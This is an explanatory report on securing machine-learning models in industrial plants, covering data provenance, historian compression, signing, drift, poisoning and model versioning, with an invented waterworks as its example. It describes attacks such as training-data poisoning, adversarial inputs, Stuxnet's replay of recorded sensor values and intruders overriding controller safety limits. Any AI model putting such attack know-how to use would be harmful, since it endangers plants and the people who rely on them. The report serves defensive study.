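# Securing machine-learning models in operational technology: provenance, versioning, drift detection and audit

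## Machine-learning models in industrial plants, and the records kept about them

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as the computers that open valves in a waterworks, balance the load on a power grid or run a bottling line. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also includes building automation and transport systems. Machine-learning models, which learn relationships from past data instead of following rules written by an engineer, are now used in these systems. Some forecast when a pump will fail, and others set a temperature or a chemical dose. The practices for building, releasing, monitoring and updating models are called MLOps, short for machine learning operations. They come from business computing, where a bad release mostly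 costs money. In a plant, a bad release can damage equipment or injure people, and staff may have to establish months later which model was running and what data it had learned from.

### What sets plant equipment apart

Most installations work in a loop. Sensors measure the process. A controller, usually an industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC), compares the readings with a target value, called the setpoint, and adjusts a pump, valve or heater to reduce the difference. A database called the historian stores the readings and control actions over time.

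Office security programmes usually rank the confidentiality of information first, then its integrity (nobody has altered it), then its availability. For OT, NIST puts safety first, followed by availability, integrity and confidentiality, although another passage of the same guide names integrity before availability. By this ranking, an altered model in service is a more serious problem than a stolen copy, because it can make the plant unsafe. A security check that halts the process whenever the check itself malfunctions can also do more harm than the attack it guards against.

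Plant equipment also stays in service longer than office equipment. NIST gives OT components a lifetime of 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five in IT, and notes that a whole system can run for more than 20. By then the vendor may have stopped supporting the software, leaving the plant unable to patch it. Installing an available patch may require an outage that the plant has to plan days or weeks ahead, and the vendor usually has to make the change. Some controllers lack the memory or computing power to run security software.

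Isolation used to make up for much of this, because OT networks were separate from other networks and ran proprietary protocols. Companies have since connected them to business systems and remote-access tools, and NIST warns that an air gap (the absence of any network link) is no longer enough. Machine-learning models further reduce isolation, because they usually need one route for data to leave the plant and another for new versions to enter.

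### Where models sit, and what they can do

Engineers commonly describe a plant's networks with the Purdue Model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, gives examples of AI at each level.

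Level 0 consists of the field devices, which are sensors and actuators. They mainly supply the data that models learn from, though a model may also check their readings for anomalies. Level 1 holds the controllers, and some modern ones run a small pre-trained model locally, for instance to balance a load or spot an anomaly. Level 2 holds the supervisory systems and screens that operators use to run one process, often called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). A model there might look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, which stores readings that a model can use to predict when a machine will need maintenance. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where large language models mostly work, using data exported from the plant.

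A model's level gives little idea of what it can do to the process. It is more useful to distinguish advisory use, in which a person acts on the model's output, from closed-loop use, in which the output changes the process directly. Control engineers already call a system closed-loop when its output feeds back into its input, as with a thermostat, so a plant can have many such loops even if its only machine-learning model is advisory.

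CISA and its partners draw much the same line between passive and active AI. They suggest putting a passive system's recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process. They urge caution with active systems, because a problem can escalate before an operator notices it, and advise owners to limit active control that has no human in the loop. Human review of a passive system adds little protection if operators approve every recommendation, and the agencies also warn that operators who rely on the model may miss whatever it misses and may lose the skill of running the plant without it.

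Even so, plants are moving towards closed-loop use. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, reports that manufacturers, grid operators and data centres are shifting AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some companies are exploring AI agents, which act on their own, in battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, which sells OT security, and gives no count of such installations.

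### An invented waterworks

From here on, this report uses the invented example of a waterworks that draws river water containing particles too fine to settle. The plant adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes the particles clump together so that they sink or a filter can catch them. Too little coagulant lets particles and the microbes attached to them through, while too much wastes chemical and may leave residues in the water.

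A machine-learning model chooses the dose from 20 inputs, including turbidity (cloudiness), pH, temperature and flow. Once a minute it sends a new dose to the controller as a setpoint, within fixed limits that the controller enforces. This is closed-loop use. The sensors and the dosing pump belong to Level 0, the controller to Level 1, the server that runs the model to Level 2 and the historian to Level 3. Engineers trained the model on two years of historian data, which at one row a minute is about 1.05 million rows and 21 million readings.

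The staff learn the quality of the treated water only hours later, after it has passed through settling and filtration. If the delay is four hours, the model sends another 240 doses before anyone can judge the first. This delay causes much of the difficulty in supervising the model.

RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* describes a system at a municipal drinking-water plant that adjusts coagulant setpoints by itself within limits that the operators manage. The company reports that chemical costs fell by 13% and that the plant's average response time fell from 12 hours to one. These figures come from the vendor and cover a single site.

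### The MLOps lifecycle and its records

MLOps grew out of DevOps, which brings together the people who write software and the people who run it, using automated tools for testing and release. MLOps adds continuous training, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues explain in *SecMLOps* (2026). A model can lose accuracy even when its code does not change, so the team has to monitor it and retrain it periodically.

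Every stage of the cycle produces or uses artefacts, which are files such as a dataset, a set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or a configuration. Every stage should also leave a record. At the waterworks the cycle looks like this:

| Stage | What happens | Artefact | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Engineers export two years of readings from the historian and clean them | Dataset | Sensors, dates, cleaning steps, who did the work |
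| Train | A training program fits the model to the dataset | Weights | Dataset, code version and settings of the run |
| Test | Engineers try the model on readings kept out of training | Test report | Test data, scores, who accepted them |
| Release | An engineer approves the model and installs it on the plant server | Package of weights, input scaling and configuration | Approval, time of installation, version replaced |
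| Run | The model sends a dose every minute | Stream of setpoints | Inference log: each output with its inputs, model version and time |
| Monitor | Software compares current inputs and results with those from training | Drift statistics and alarms | Each alarm and the response to it |
| Retrain | Engineers repeat the cycle with newer data | New dataset and new weights | Reason for retraining, link to the earlier model |

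The terms provenance and lineage cover much of the right-hand column. Provenance is the record of where an artefact came from, who handled it and what they did to it. Lineage is the graph that links each model to the data, code and earlier models used to make it, and to anything engineers later made from it.

The records are most useful when they are linked. If tests show cloudy water one afternoon, an engineer can look up the morning's doses in the inference log and find the model version there. The engineer can then use the release record to find the approval and weights for that version, and the training record to find the dataset behind those weights. If the log lacks the version, the engineer cannot trace the doses any further, however thorough the other records are.

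*Embedding the MLOps Lifecycle into OT Reference Models* (Schindler, Binder and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar cycle, with data and model management at its centre because most other phases exchange artefacts with it. The paper also explains why the cycle fits badly in a plant. MLOps favours continual updates, while OT engineers design for stability and deterministic behaviour. The time a model takes to produce an output can vary, which strict control timing may not allow. A plant that runs around the clock also offers few chances to test in production, so engineers need an isolated sandbox that imitates it. At a waterworks that changes its dose once a minute, timing is hardly a problem, but testing is difficult because every trial takes hours to judge.

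### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, produced by a fixed calculation. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. An engineer can therefore compare the hash of the model file on the plant server with the hash stored for the tested model to check that the files are the same. The check will miss a replaced file if the attacker can also replace the stored hash.

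A digital signature addresses that weakness with a private key, a secret number that the signer uses to compute a signature from the file's hash. The matching public key lets anyone verify the signature but not produce one. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but that person may have stolen the key, and the model may still be a bad one.

### Error, natural change and tampering

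Suppose the dose at the waterworks creeps upward over a month. Somebody may have made a mistake, such as swapping two sensor columns or mixing up units. The river may have changed after a wildfire or an unusually wet spring, so that conditions no longer resemble the two years of training data. Or somebody may have deliberately altered the training data, the model file or the sensor readings. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two best-known attacks on models by the stage at which they occur. In data poisoning, the attacker manipulates the training data to skew what the model learns. Adversarial examples are used later, when the model is in operation. They are inputs changed so slightly that they look normal to a person but lead the model to a wrong output.

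All of these could look alike on a chart of the dose, yet they call for different responses. Retraining on recent data makes sense if the river has changed, but after data poisoning it could train the model on the attacker's data a second time.

Public evidence about error in dosing models mostly describes a general weakness rather than particular incidents. Huang, Chen and colleagues observe in *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model* that most attempts to automate coagulant dosing use models that learn from human judgements, and that differences between operators often lead to poor dosing and unstable water quality. A model trained on those judgements may reproduce their inconsistencies. Checking hashes or signatures would not reveal this fault, because neither the data nor the model would have been altered.

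CISA and its partners list drift as a known risk. They warn that a model may become less accurate when it receives data that its training data did not represent, or when the plant changes its production process. They do not describe a plant where drift caused damage.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker altering a machine-learning model in a working plant. The agencies warn that attackers can manipulate AI data, models and deployment software, but they cite no incident.

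Attacks on the controllers around such models are well documented. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory written with six other US government bodies and last updated in July 2026, describes how intruders reached PLCs over the internet. They copied the project files, which hold a controller's program, then changed or deleted parts of the logic. They disabled critical shutdown and alarm functions and manipulated the data on operators' screens. At one US site, the intruders' replacement file kept the logic that later steps of the process needed but added instructions that overrode the ones that enforced safe operating limits.

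The attacks continued through the summer. CISA counted more than 100 US water systems among the targets in July, and the consequences included boil-water notices and a return to manual operation, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. The physical effects seem to have been modest so far. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports altered water pressure in some towns and precautionary notices. US officials warned in August that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device common in critical infrastructure.

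These incidents involved conventional controller logic, but they matter for models too, because an intruder with the right access could also replace a model file. The waterworks also relies on its controller to keep the dose within fixed limits, and the intruders at the US site overrode protections of that kind. Anyone who can falsify the readings on an operator's screen may also be able to falsify the readings sent to the historian, and the model would then be retrained on false data.

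The lack of confirmed cases is not strong evidence that none has occurred. Lee writes that after an incident, too many organisations cannot determine what happened, when or why, because they have invested little in monitoring OT or monitor only IT. Lee has a commercial interest in that diagnosis, but a plant without an inference log would struggle to tell a tampered model from one that had drifted, and so would have no confirmed case to report.

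### The December 2025 joint guidance

On December 3, 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published the guidance that supplied the Purdue examples. The American agencies were CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center. The others were the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Several companies also contributed, including BP, Cisco and Nozomi Networks. The guidance focuses on machine learning, large language models and AI agents.

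Its four principles follow the order in which an owner would meet the questions:

- **Understand AI.** Owners should know the risks and the secure development lifecycle, and train their staff, for example to check a model's output against other sensors. The agencies add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.
- **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** Owners should ask whether an established technology would do the job. They should also control who can reach their operating data, and require vendors to disclose the AI inside their products and let the operator switch it off.
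- **Establish governance and assurance.** This covers assigned responsibilities, regular audits, and testing away from the live plant before a model goes into production.
- **Embed oversight and failsafes.** Owners should log inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. They should also set thresholds for going back to non-AI control, which at the waterworks would mean a fallback controller, a conventional one that takes over when the model is unavailable or out of bounds.

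The guidance is voluntary and does not change existing law, so any legal duty to keep records must come from elsewhere. It is also much firmer on aims than on methods, and gives no procedure for versioning or signing a model. The agencies ask owners to make AI decisions traceable but concede that a robust audit trail may be difficult to produce. They also note that current international AI standards are broadly written for IT environments.

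There is also an organisational gap, since somebody has to decide where in a plant each stage of the lifecycle belongs. Schindler and colleagues tried to settle this with reference models that OT engineers already use. ISA-95, a standard with five levels much like Purdue's, was too coarse because deployment or retraining could happen on the shop floor or at enterprise level depending on the case, which left the boundaries of responsibility unclear. RAMI 4.0 worked better. This model for networked industry, developed in Germany, adds a lifecycle axis and a set of layers from the physical asset up to the business process. In their mapping, training happens on the larger computers at station or enterprise level, a finished model runs close to the controller when timing is tight, and retraining becomes part of the plant's existing maintenance phases.

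Schindler and colleagues tried the mapping on a testbed that imitates a production line with three injection-moulding machines, four robotic arms and a conveyor belt. This was a modelling exercise and did not measure downtime or how quickly staff would notice a faulty model. Because the management of data and models touches every level and layer of the scheme, they set it alongside the whole structure instead of giving it a single place. A plant that wants complete records will have to put somebody explicitly in charge of them.

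## Where the training data came from

A model learns its behaviour from its training data, so an error in the data can lead to a wrong dose. The training table at the waterworks is too long to check by eye, so engineers need a record of how the numbers got there, both to decide whether to use them and to find the bad ones later.

### Provenance, quality and integrity

The provenance of a sensor reading covers its origin (which instrument took it, where and when), its custody (which systems and people have held it) and its transformation (how it has been changed). People often confuse provenance with quality or integrity.

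Data quality is how well data suit their purpose. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin, 2025) describes a system that scores it on dimensions such as accuracy, completeness, consistency and timeliness, and reports a trial on a vacuum-pumping process in a steel plant.

Data integrity, in the narrow sense, means that nobody has altered the data since a given moment. A hash taken at that moment can test this. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and partners, uses a broader definition, borrowed from the US intelligence agencies, that counts provenance and lineage as part of integrity. A vendor who promises "data integrity" could be using the term in either sense.

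Sensor readings can have a complete history and a matching hash and still be wrong, for example because the sensor's lens was dirty. Accurate readings may also arrive in a spreadsheet with no history, so nobody can tell which pipe they came from or whether someone has deleted days with inconvenient readings.

### From the river to the training table

Suppose the river reaches 42 NTU (nephelometric turbidity units, a measure of how much light the particles in the water scatter) during a storm. A sample line carries some of the water to a turbidimeter. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Generating High-Quality Turbidity Data in Drinking Water Treatment Plants* (2019), the turbidimeter takes a reading about once a second, filters out readings that appear to come from air bubbles, and by default sends on the average of the last 30, so even the first number to leave the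 instrument has been calculated from several readings.

Calibration also changes a turbidity meter's readings. Technicians compare the meter with a standard of known turbidity and adjust it if necessary. Unless the calibration log includes the readings from both before and after the adjustment, nobody can tell how much the adjustment changed them or how far off the previous months' data were.

The value usually travels to the controller as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If that range represents 0 to 100 NTU, a reading of 42 NTU becomes 10.72 milliamps. The instrument and the controller must use the same scale. If somebody widened the instrument's range from 50 to 100 NTU without updating the controller, the controller would convert 10.72 milliamps to 21 NTU, and every later system would store half the true value. A dated log of scale changes at both ends would reveal the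 mismatch.

*SCADA Alarms for Treatment Plants* (Hofeld and Nusrala, 2021) describes an alarm test during a 2016 survey of a filtration plant. Someone lifted the head off a turbidimeter, which produced a spike of 8 NTU. The alarm worked, but the plant's system could not record anything above 1 NTU because of how the controller's input was set up. The New Mexico Environment Department (2017) describes a range of 0 to 1 NTU as common on filter outlets and warns that it caps the data during filter upsets. A model trained on such data could not learn how severe an upset was.

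Manufacturers usually set an instrument's control unit to keep sending the last value it received when the signal is lost, and EPA warns that this can hide the fault for days. It recommends sending a preset value that operators would recognise at once, or raising an alarm when a reading has not changed in its third decimal place for 15 minutes. Engineers building the training table can also use the preset value to identify when the signal was lost.

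#### What the historian keeps

Many historians discard most of what they receive. In AVEVA's PI system, a widely used historian, an interface first drops readings within a set band around the last reported value, as AVEVA explains. The remaining readings then go through swinging-door compression, which AVEVA's *Compression testing* describes.

Say the historian last stored 40.0 NTU at 14:00, and the permitted deviation is 1 NTU. At 14:01 a reading of 40.4 arrives. The software draws two lines from the stored point, one passing 1 NTU above the new reading and one 1 NTU below. At 14:02 the reading is 41.0. A straight line from the stored point to this reading runs between the two lines, so the software discards the 14:01 reading and narrows the gap between them. At 14:03 the reading jumps to 45.0, which falls outside the lines, so the software stores the 14:02 reading and starts again from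 there. A later query for 14:01 returns 40.5, a point on the line between the two stored values.

An error of 0.1 NTU hardly matters for a trend chart, but compression can distort statistical results, so AVEVA's *Compression guidelines* are too optimistic for statistical work in saying that the method does not lose significant data. In *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004) compressed three uncompressed flow records from BP, each almost three hours long. The mean shifted slightly and the variance shrank. Engineers look for shifts in the mean of about that size when they search for leaks, so compression can make data look as if there is a leak. The paper suggests using data compressed up to threefold with caution, and advises against using data compressed further. In an archive from another company, only five of 21 sensors met that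 limit, and the worst had a compression factor of about 94.

Compression can also make a model seem more accurate than it is. In *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems*, Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues (2025) found in simulated signals that overly aggressive compression hid 35% of brief anomalies. Yet several models, including linear regression and random forests, made much smaller errors on compressed temperature data than on the raw data. Faqehi and colleagues suggest that compression may have made the signal easier to learn. A more worrying explanation is that the models may have scored well on straight segments produced by the historian, which Thornhill and colleagues observed are highly predictable. In service, the models would receive live readings, which include noise.

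Engineers can test for compression without knowing the settings. On a straight line, each value is the average of its neighbours, so the second difference, y(i+1) − 2y(i) + y(i−1), is zero. If N values contain n such zeros, the estimated compression factor is N / (N − n). Ten values with six zeros give a factor of 2.5. The test needs data at the original sampling interval. In an example from Thornhill and colleagues, ten-second data with a true factor of 24 appear to have a factor of only 4 when the historian rebuilds them at one-minute intervals. The waterworks exports its data once a minute, so it could easily underestimate compression in the same way. The better remedy is to set the permitted deviation to zero for every sensor that feeds a model, so that the historian drops only repeated or perfectly aligned values, and to record the date of the change.

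People can also edit stored values. AVEVA's *Edit* describes the records created when a user changes a value from 150 to 159. One audit record holds the user's name and the new value, another holds the old and new values, and the edited reading is flagged as substituted. An investigator needs both records, and an export containing only times and values omits the flag.

#### Building the table

The sensors report at different moments, but a training table needs one value per sensor per minute. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) calls for analysts to choose between holding the last value until the next one arrives and drawing a straight line between the two. A line between readings at 14:00 and 14:10 gives a value for 14:05 that depends on the later reading, which a live model would not yet have. The product described in *Validate and Enable Machine Learning in Industrial AI* (2020) avoids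 this by defaulting to the last value received, both in training and in live use. If the waterworks historian stored a reading from each sensor once every ten minutes on average, only about 2.1 million of the 21 million values in its training table would be measurements.

Unit conversion is simpler, but treating litres per second as cubic metres per hour makes a flow wrong by a factor of 3.6. Problems with flags are harder to notice. The OPC Foundation, which publishes a standard for exchanging industrial data, gives an example of a historian that is set to include readings marked "uncertain" in averages, and in which staff annotated the same reading on two different days. Two exports made a few days apart could therefore treat the same minute differently.

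Removing outliers can delete the storm data from the training set. Suppose the river exceeded 200 NTU for 50 hours in two years. Those hours fill 3,000 one-minute rows, or 0.3% of the table, and a rule that drops the highest 0.5% of turbidity values would delete all of them. The model would then go into service without having been trained on a storm. The plant should keep the untouched export, the version of the script that processed it, and a list of the rows that each rule removed, so that reviewers can see what was lost.

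### Signing at the sensor, gateway and historian

A plant could attach digital signatures at several points along this route. In the table below, a gateway is a device that passes data from the control network to other systems.

| Signed by | What a valid signature shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A device with this key produced this reading, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the reading is right, and whether the sensor is on the right pipe |
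| Gateway | The value had this form when it left the gateway | What happened in the sensor, the wiring and the controller |
| Historian | The historian stored or exported this value | Whether the value was already false when it arrived |

A signature made at the sensor protects readings over the longest part of their path to the training set, but it no longer applies once the readings are processed. For example, the average of 30 signed readings is a new number that no sensor has signed. The plant has to keep the signed originals or have each later step sign its result and identify the inputs. The sensor must also include a time or a running count in each signed message, because otherwise an attacker could record a genuine message and send it again.

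Many field devices cannot sign the data they send. A 4–20 milliamp current, for example, has no room for a signature. Control Global's *What does the lack of cybersecurity in Level 0 devices mean* reports that equipment suppliers in a working group begun in 2017 acknowledged that older field devices could not meet the industry's security standard for components and would need other protection. A technician's hand-held communicator can also change a sensor's identity, and there is often little chance of telling whether the change was an attack or a mistake, as the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2018) points out.

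Digital links are often no better. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) introduces the results of CISA's interviews with plant owners and operators about secure communication, published in February 2026. MeriTalk reports that many still use protocols without basic authentication or integrity checks, although secure versions have existed for more than two decades. Cost and fear of interrupting the process deter them from switching. A cheaper option is to keep the old protocol and add a gateway that authenticates the traffic, but Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* notes that this protects nothing beyond the gateway's reach. Lopez, Liefer and colleagues, in *Enhancing Critical Infrastructure and Key Resources (CIKR) Level-0 Physical Process*, investigated recognising pressure transmitters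 by peculiarities of their electrical signals. This might expose a swapped device, but it would not show that the reading is correct.

In most existing plants, data first receives a trustworthy signature at the gateway or the historian, after any calibration, scaling and signal faults have affected it.

### The May 2025 guidance on data security

*AI Data Security* is more specific than the December 2025 guidance on AI in OT. NSA and its partners make ten general recommendations and add measures against particular risks. The ones that bear most directly on provenance are:

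- Use authoritative sources where possible, and log the path that data take through the system. Keep this history in a signed database that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones.
- Compare hashes to detect changes in storage and in transit.
- Sign the original dataset, and have whoever revises it sign the revision. The signatures should use methods that resist attack by quantum computers.
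- Check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, and sign it at that moment.
- Store every lasting change as a new entry with a description of what changed.
- Verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.
- Ask outside suppliers of data or models to certify that their products are free of known compromised data.

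The remaining advice is ordinary data security, including access controls, encryption, certified storage, secure deletion and regular risk assessments. CISA's later OT guidance adds that owners should know where their training data are stored and what access the vendor has. CISA and its partners prefer the plant to push data out to the AI system, so the system needs no persistent connection into the control network.

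At the waterworks, one engineer would sign the two-year export on the day it left the historian. A colleague who converted the flow units would save a new version, describe the change and sign it. The training program would not start on any version whose signature failed. This takes little effort and would catch someone who altered the file afterwards, but it would not catch the halved turbidity values, because they were already in the historian.

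Much of the document concerns data scraped from the web, and some of its advice suits a plant poorly. The agencies recommend using anomaly detection to remove suspicious points before training and say suspicious data should not be stored. But a statistical filter would flag accurate readings taken during a storm, and a false reading may be the only evidence of a fault or an intrusion. A plant would do better to move suspicious rows to a separate file and compare them with weather and maintenance records before deciding whether to remove them.

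### Authentic records of false readings

A signed sensor reading can still be wrong. If the waterworks has even an excellent turbidimeter that signs every reading, algae on its lens could add 10 NTU to each value and all the signatures would remain valid. NSA and its partners make the same point about credentials attached to digital media, which give context about origin but cannot by themselves establish that the content is true.

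Fouling is routine. EPA's *Turbidity Methods & Measurement* (1999) warns that growth and scale in long sample lines can affect readings, and NEMS's field-measurement standard, *Turbidity Recording* (2025), includes fouling among the environmental factors that degrade data.

The effect of a dirty turbidity sensor lens on the model depends on how the plant chose its past doses. Suppose operators chose them by testing beakers of river water, so the doses suited the river's actual turbidity. If the sensor showed 30 NTU when the water was at 20, the model learned to give the dose for 20 when the sensor reads 30. Once a technician cleans the lens, water at 30 NTU will get too little coagulant. Provenance helps with the repair. If the maintenance log gives the date of the cleaning and the readings drop by 10 NTU that day, engineers can work backwards to find the affected rows.

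Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, is a harder case because the false readings were deliberate. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the security analyst Ralph Langner describes how one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop while it manipulated the valves. The operators saw a healthy process, and the controller's legitimate program also received the recorded values, so nothing triggered it to intervene.

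A signature added by a historian or gateway downstream of that controller would have authenticated the replayed data. Signatures added by the sensors, with a running count, could have exposed the replay if an independent system had checked them. Without such a check, the archive would show a period of sabotage as normal operation, and a model trained on it would learn from values the process never produced.

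#### Checks against the physical process

Since signatures cannot settle whether a reading is true, the plant has to compare it with something else that it knows about the process.

Redundant sensors are the most direct check on turbidity readings. If two disagree, there is a problem, and a third usually shows which one is wrong. The sensors should not share a sample line, because growth in the line would affect them all in the same way. Measuring a hand-collected sample on a laboratory instrument is slower but gives a more independent check. CISA and its partners also count the human senses as alternative sensors.

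A mass balance works for quantities that cannot appear or vanish, such as the coagulant. At a flow of 500 cubic metres an hour and a dose of 30 milligrams per litre, the plant should use 15 kilograms an hour, or 360 a day. If the storage tank has lost 450 kilograms in a day, either the average dose was 37.5 milligrams per litre or the flow meter, the tank gauge or the log is wrong. The balance does not show which explanation is correct, and it cannot test the turbidity reading. Engineers should calculate it from uncompressed totals because compression can distort averages.

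Some checks need only one sensor. For example, a reading that shows a large body of water warming by 20 degrees in a minute must be wrong. A real signal also carries noise that should not repeat exactly, so software that looks for repetition ought to detect a 21-second loop, unless the historian has smoothed the noise away.

All these checks depend on the signals being independent. If every signal passes through one controller, an intruder who controls it can invent a consistent set of readings, including a tank level that falls at the right rate. At least one reading used for comparison should reach the staff by another route, even if someone has to walk to the tank and record it by hand. Small errors will still go undetected because the checks have to tolerate normal disagreement between instruments.

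### When "normal" data are not normal

An anomaly detector for a plant often learns only from normal operation and raises an alarm when something differs from it. If records of an attack slip into the training data, the detector learns to treat them as normal. This may happen through carelessness, for example when somebody merges two exports or marks the wrong hours as an incident.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (August 2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured how much contaminated training data harms anomaly detectors. They used SWaT, a public dataset from a water-treatment testbed, which has 449,919 records of 44 variables. About 12% of the records came from attacks. They trained 11 detectors on normal records, then repeated the training with data contaminated in one of three ways. They added randomly chosen attack records, added the attack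 records closest to the average normal state, or added a little random noise to normal records. The contamination equalled 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. The data for setting alarm thresholds and for the final test stayed uncontaminated.

The score is F1, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks the detector catches. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | How it judges a new record | F1 with clean data | Largest loss |
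|---|---|---|---|
| ABOD | Angles to nearby training records | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| LOF | Density of nearby training records | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing a 30-step sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one record | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| CBLOF | Distance to clusters of training records | 0.754 | 0.182 |
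| MCD | Distance from a robust centre | 0.726 | 0.126 |
| One-class SVM | Boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Error after a linear summary | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| HBOS | Histogram of each variable | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | Ease of separating the record by random splits | 0.733 | 0.000 |

Most of the detectors that scored best on clean data were among the most fragile. Adding just 1% of random attack records cut the LSTM autoencoder's score from 0.881 to about 0.440 and ABOD's from 0.874 to about 0.305. A plant that chose its detector by scores on clean data alone would probably have picked one of these. PCA and the SVM lost about 0.07 at the start and then held fairly steady. The isolation forest's score did not drop, but it missed 42% of the attack records even with clean data.

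The losses of ABOD, LOF and KNN are probably larger than they would be in a plant. These methods compare a record with its nearest neighbours, and the study divided the records at random, so moments from the same attack could fall in both the training and the test data. A contaminated detector's training data may therefore have included a near-copy of the attack it was tested on. Ozbek and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring moments could be split in this way. The LSTM autoencoder was tested on a later stretch of the attack period, but its contaminating records came from the randomly divided pool, so some overlap is possible there too.

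Random noise did little harm, but Ozbek and colleagues tested only one noise level and caution that the result does not extend to biased or persistent sensor errors. A fouled lens produces such an error. They also used a single dataset and trained each detector from scratch, so they did not test an attacker who shifts the data slightly before each retraining.

One per cent of the waterworks' two-year table is about a week of data. If intruders had been in the plant that week and nobody had marked the dates, a detector trained on the table would treat their activity as normal. Signing the dataset would not help, since the records are genuine. An incident log would help if engineers checked its dates against the table before each training run.

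## What counts as a version of a model, and whether it can be rebuilt

If the waterworks staff learn in autumn that intruders were in the plant for a week in spring, they will want to know which models were trained on data from that week and whether they can rebuild those models without it. Both tasks depend on what the plant has stored as a version of each model. Storing only the file of weights is not enough, because the weights alone do not determine the dose.

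### What a version identifier has to cover

Before a reading reaches the model, software usually rescales it by subtracting the training data's average and dividing by its spread. Suppose the average turbidity was 20 NTU and the spread 15 NTU. With the other 19 inputs held constant, the model sets the dose to 20 + 8z milligrams per litre, where z is the rescaled turbidity. A reading of 42 NTU gives z = 1.47 and a dose of 31.7. If somebody installs a scaling file made from newer data, with an average of 25 and a spread of 20, the same reading gives z = 0.85 and a dose of 26.8, even though the weights and their hash haven't changed.

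Other parts of the installation can also change the dose, or the plant's response to it, while the weights stay the same:

| Part | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Code that defines the model's structure | A programmer alters the function applied between two layers |
| Preprocessing code and scaling constants | The dose at 42 NTU falls from 31.7 to 26.8 |
| Map from sensors to inputs | The pH reading arrives in the column for temperature |
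| Units and instrument ranges | Flow arrives in litres per second instead of cubic metres per hour |
| Rule for missing readings | The software fills a gap with an average instead of the last value |
| Output conversion and limits | A new ceiling of 40 milligrams per litre cuts off the doses for storms |
| Alarm thresholds and fallback rule | The fallback controller takes over later than before |
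| Runtime (libraries, number format, processor) | A new library rounds differently, which can tip a result across a threshold |

Engineers can bind these parts together with a manifest, a short file that lists each part and its hash. The hash of the manifest is the version identifier, because changing any listed part changes that hash. A name such as "dosing model 4" is less reliable, since somebody can attach it to a different file. The manifest should also include the hash of the controller program that enforces the dose limits, which are easy to forget because that program is on a different machine from the model.

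This kind of identifier is deliberately oversensitive. It changes when someone corrects a spelling mistake in a comment, even though every dose stays the same. Matching identifiers show that all the listed parts match, but a difference only gives engineers a reason to look at what changed.

*AI Asset Management for Manufacturing (AIM4M)* (Rauh, Süner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a lifecycle for factory AI with separate record sheets, called cards, for the use case, dataset, model and deployment. A separate deployment card makes sense because the same weights can give different doses for the same water at two waterworks with different sensors. Rauh and colleagues had not yet tested the process in a case study when they published the paper.

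### A recalibrated sensor

Suppose a technician recalibrates the turbidimeter, and water that used to read 42 NTU now reads 38. The dose falls from 31.7 to 29.6 milligrams per litre. At a flow of 500 cubic metres an hour, the plant uses about 26 kilograms less coagulant a day. The calibration settings are stored inside the instrument, so the files in the manifest and the version identifier don't change. As with the dirty lens, whether the lower dose is better depends on which readings the model was trained on.

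The plant could add the calibration settings to the manifest. But if technicians recalibrated each of 20 instruments once a month, there would be 240 new versions a year, and the staff would probably start approving them without checking. It would be better to have one identifier for the release, which changes only when engineers approve a new release, and another for the state of the instruments, which changes at every calibration. The inference log would store both with each dose.

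Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory, plans an identifier similar to the second one for its accelerators. In *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex*, Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues (2026) recommend hashing key parameters such as calibration coefficients and the accelerator's run mode. Users could then quickly tell whether two readings were taken under the same conditions, without tracing every change of settings.

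Such a hash covers only settings that are stored digitally. It would not change if a technician made an adjustment by hand and wrote it in a notebook, or if algae grew on a lens. It also doesn't show how far the readings moved, so the plant still needs the calibration log.

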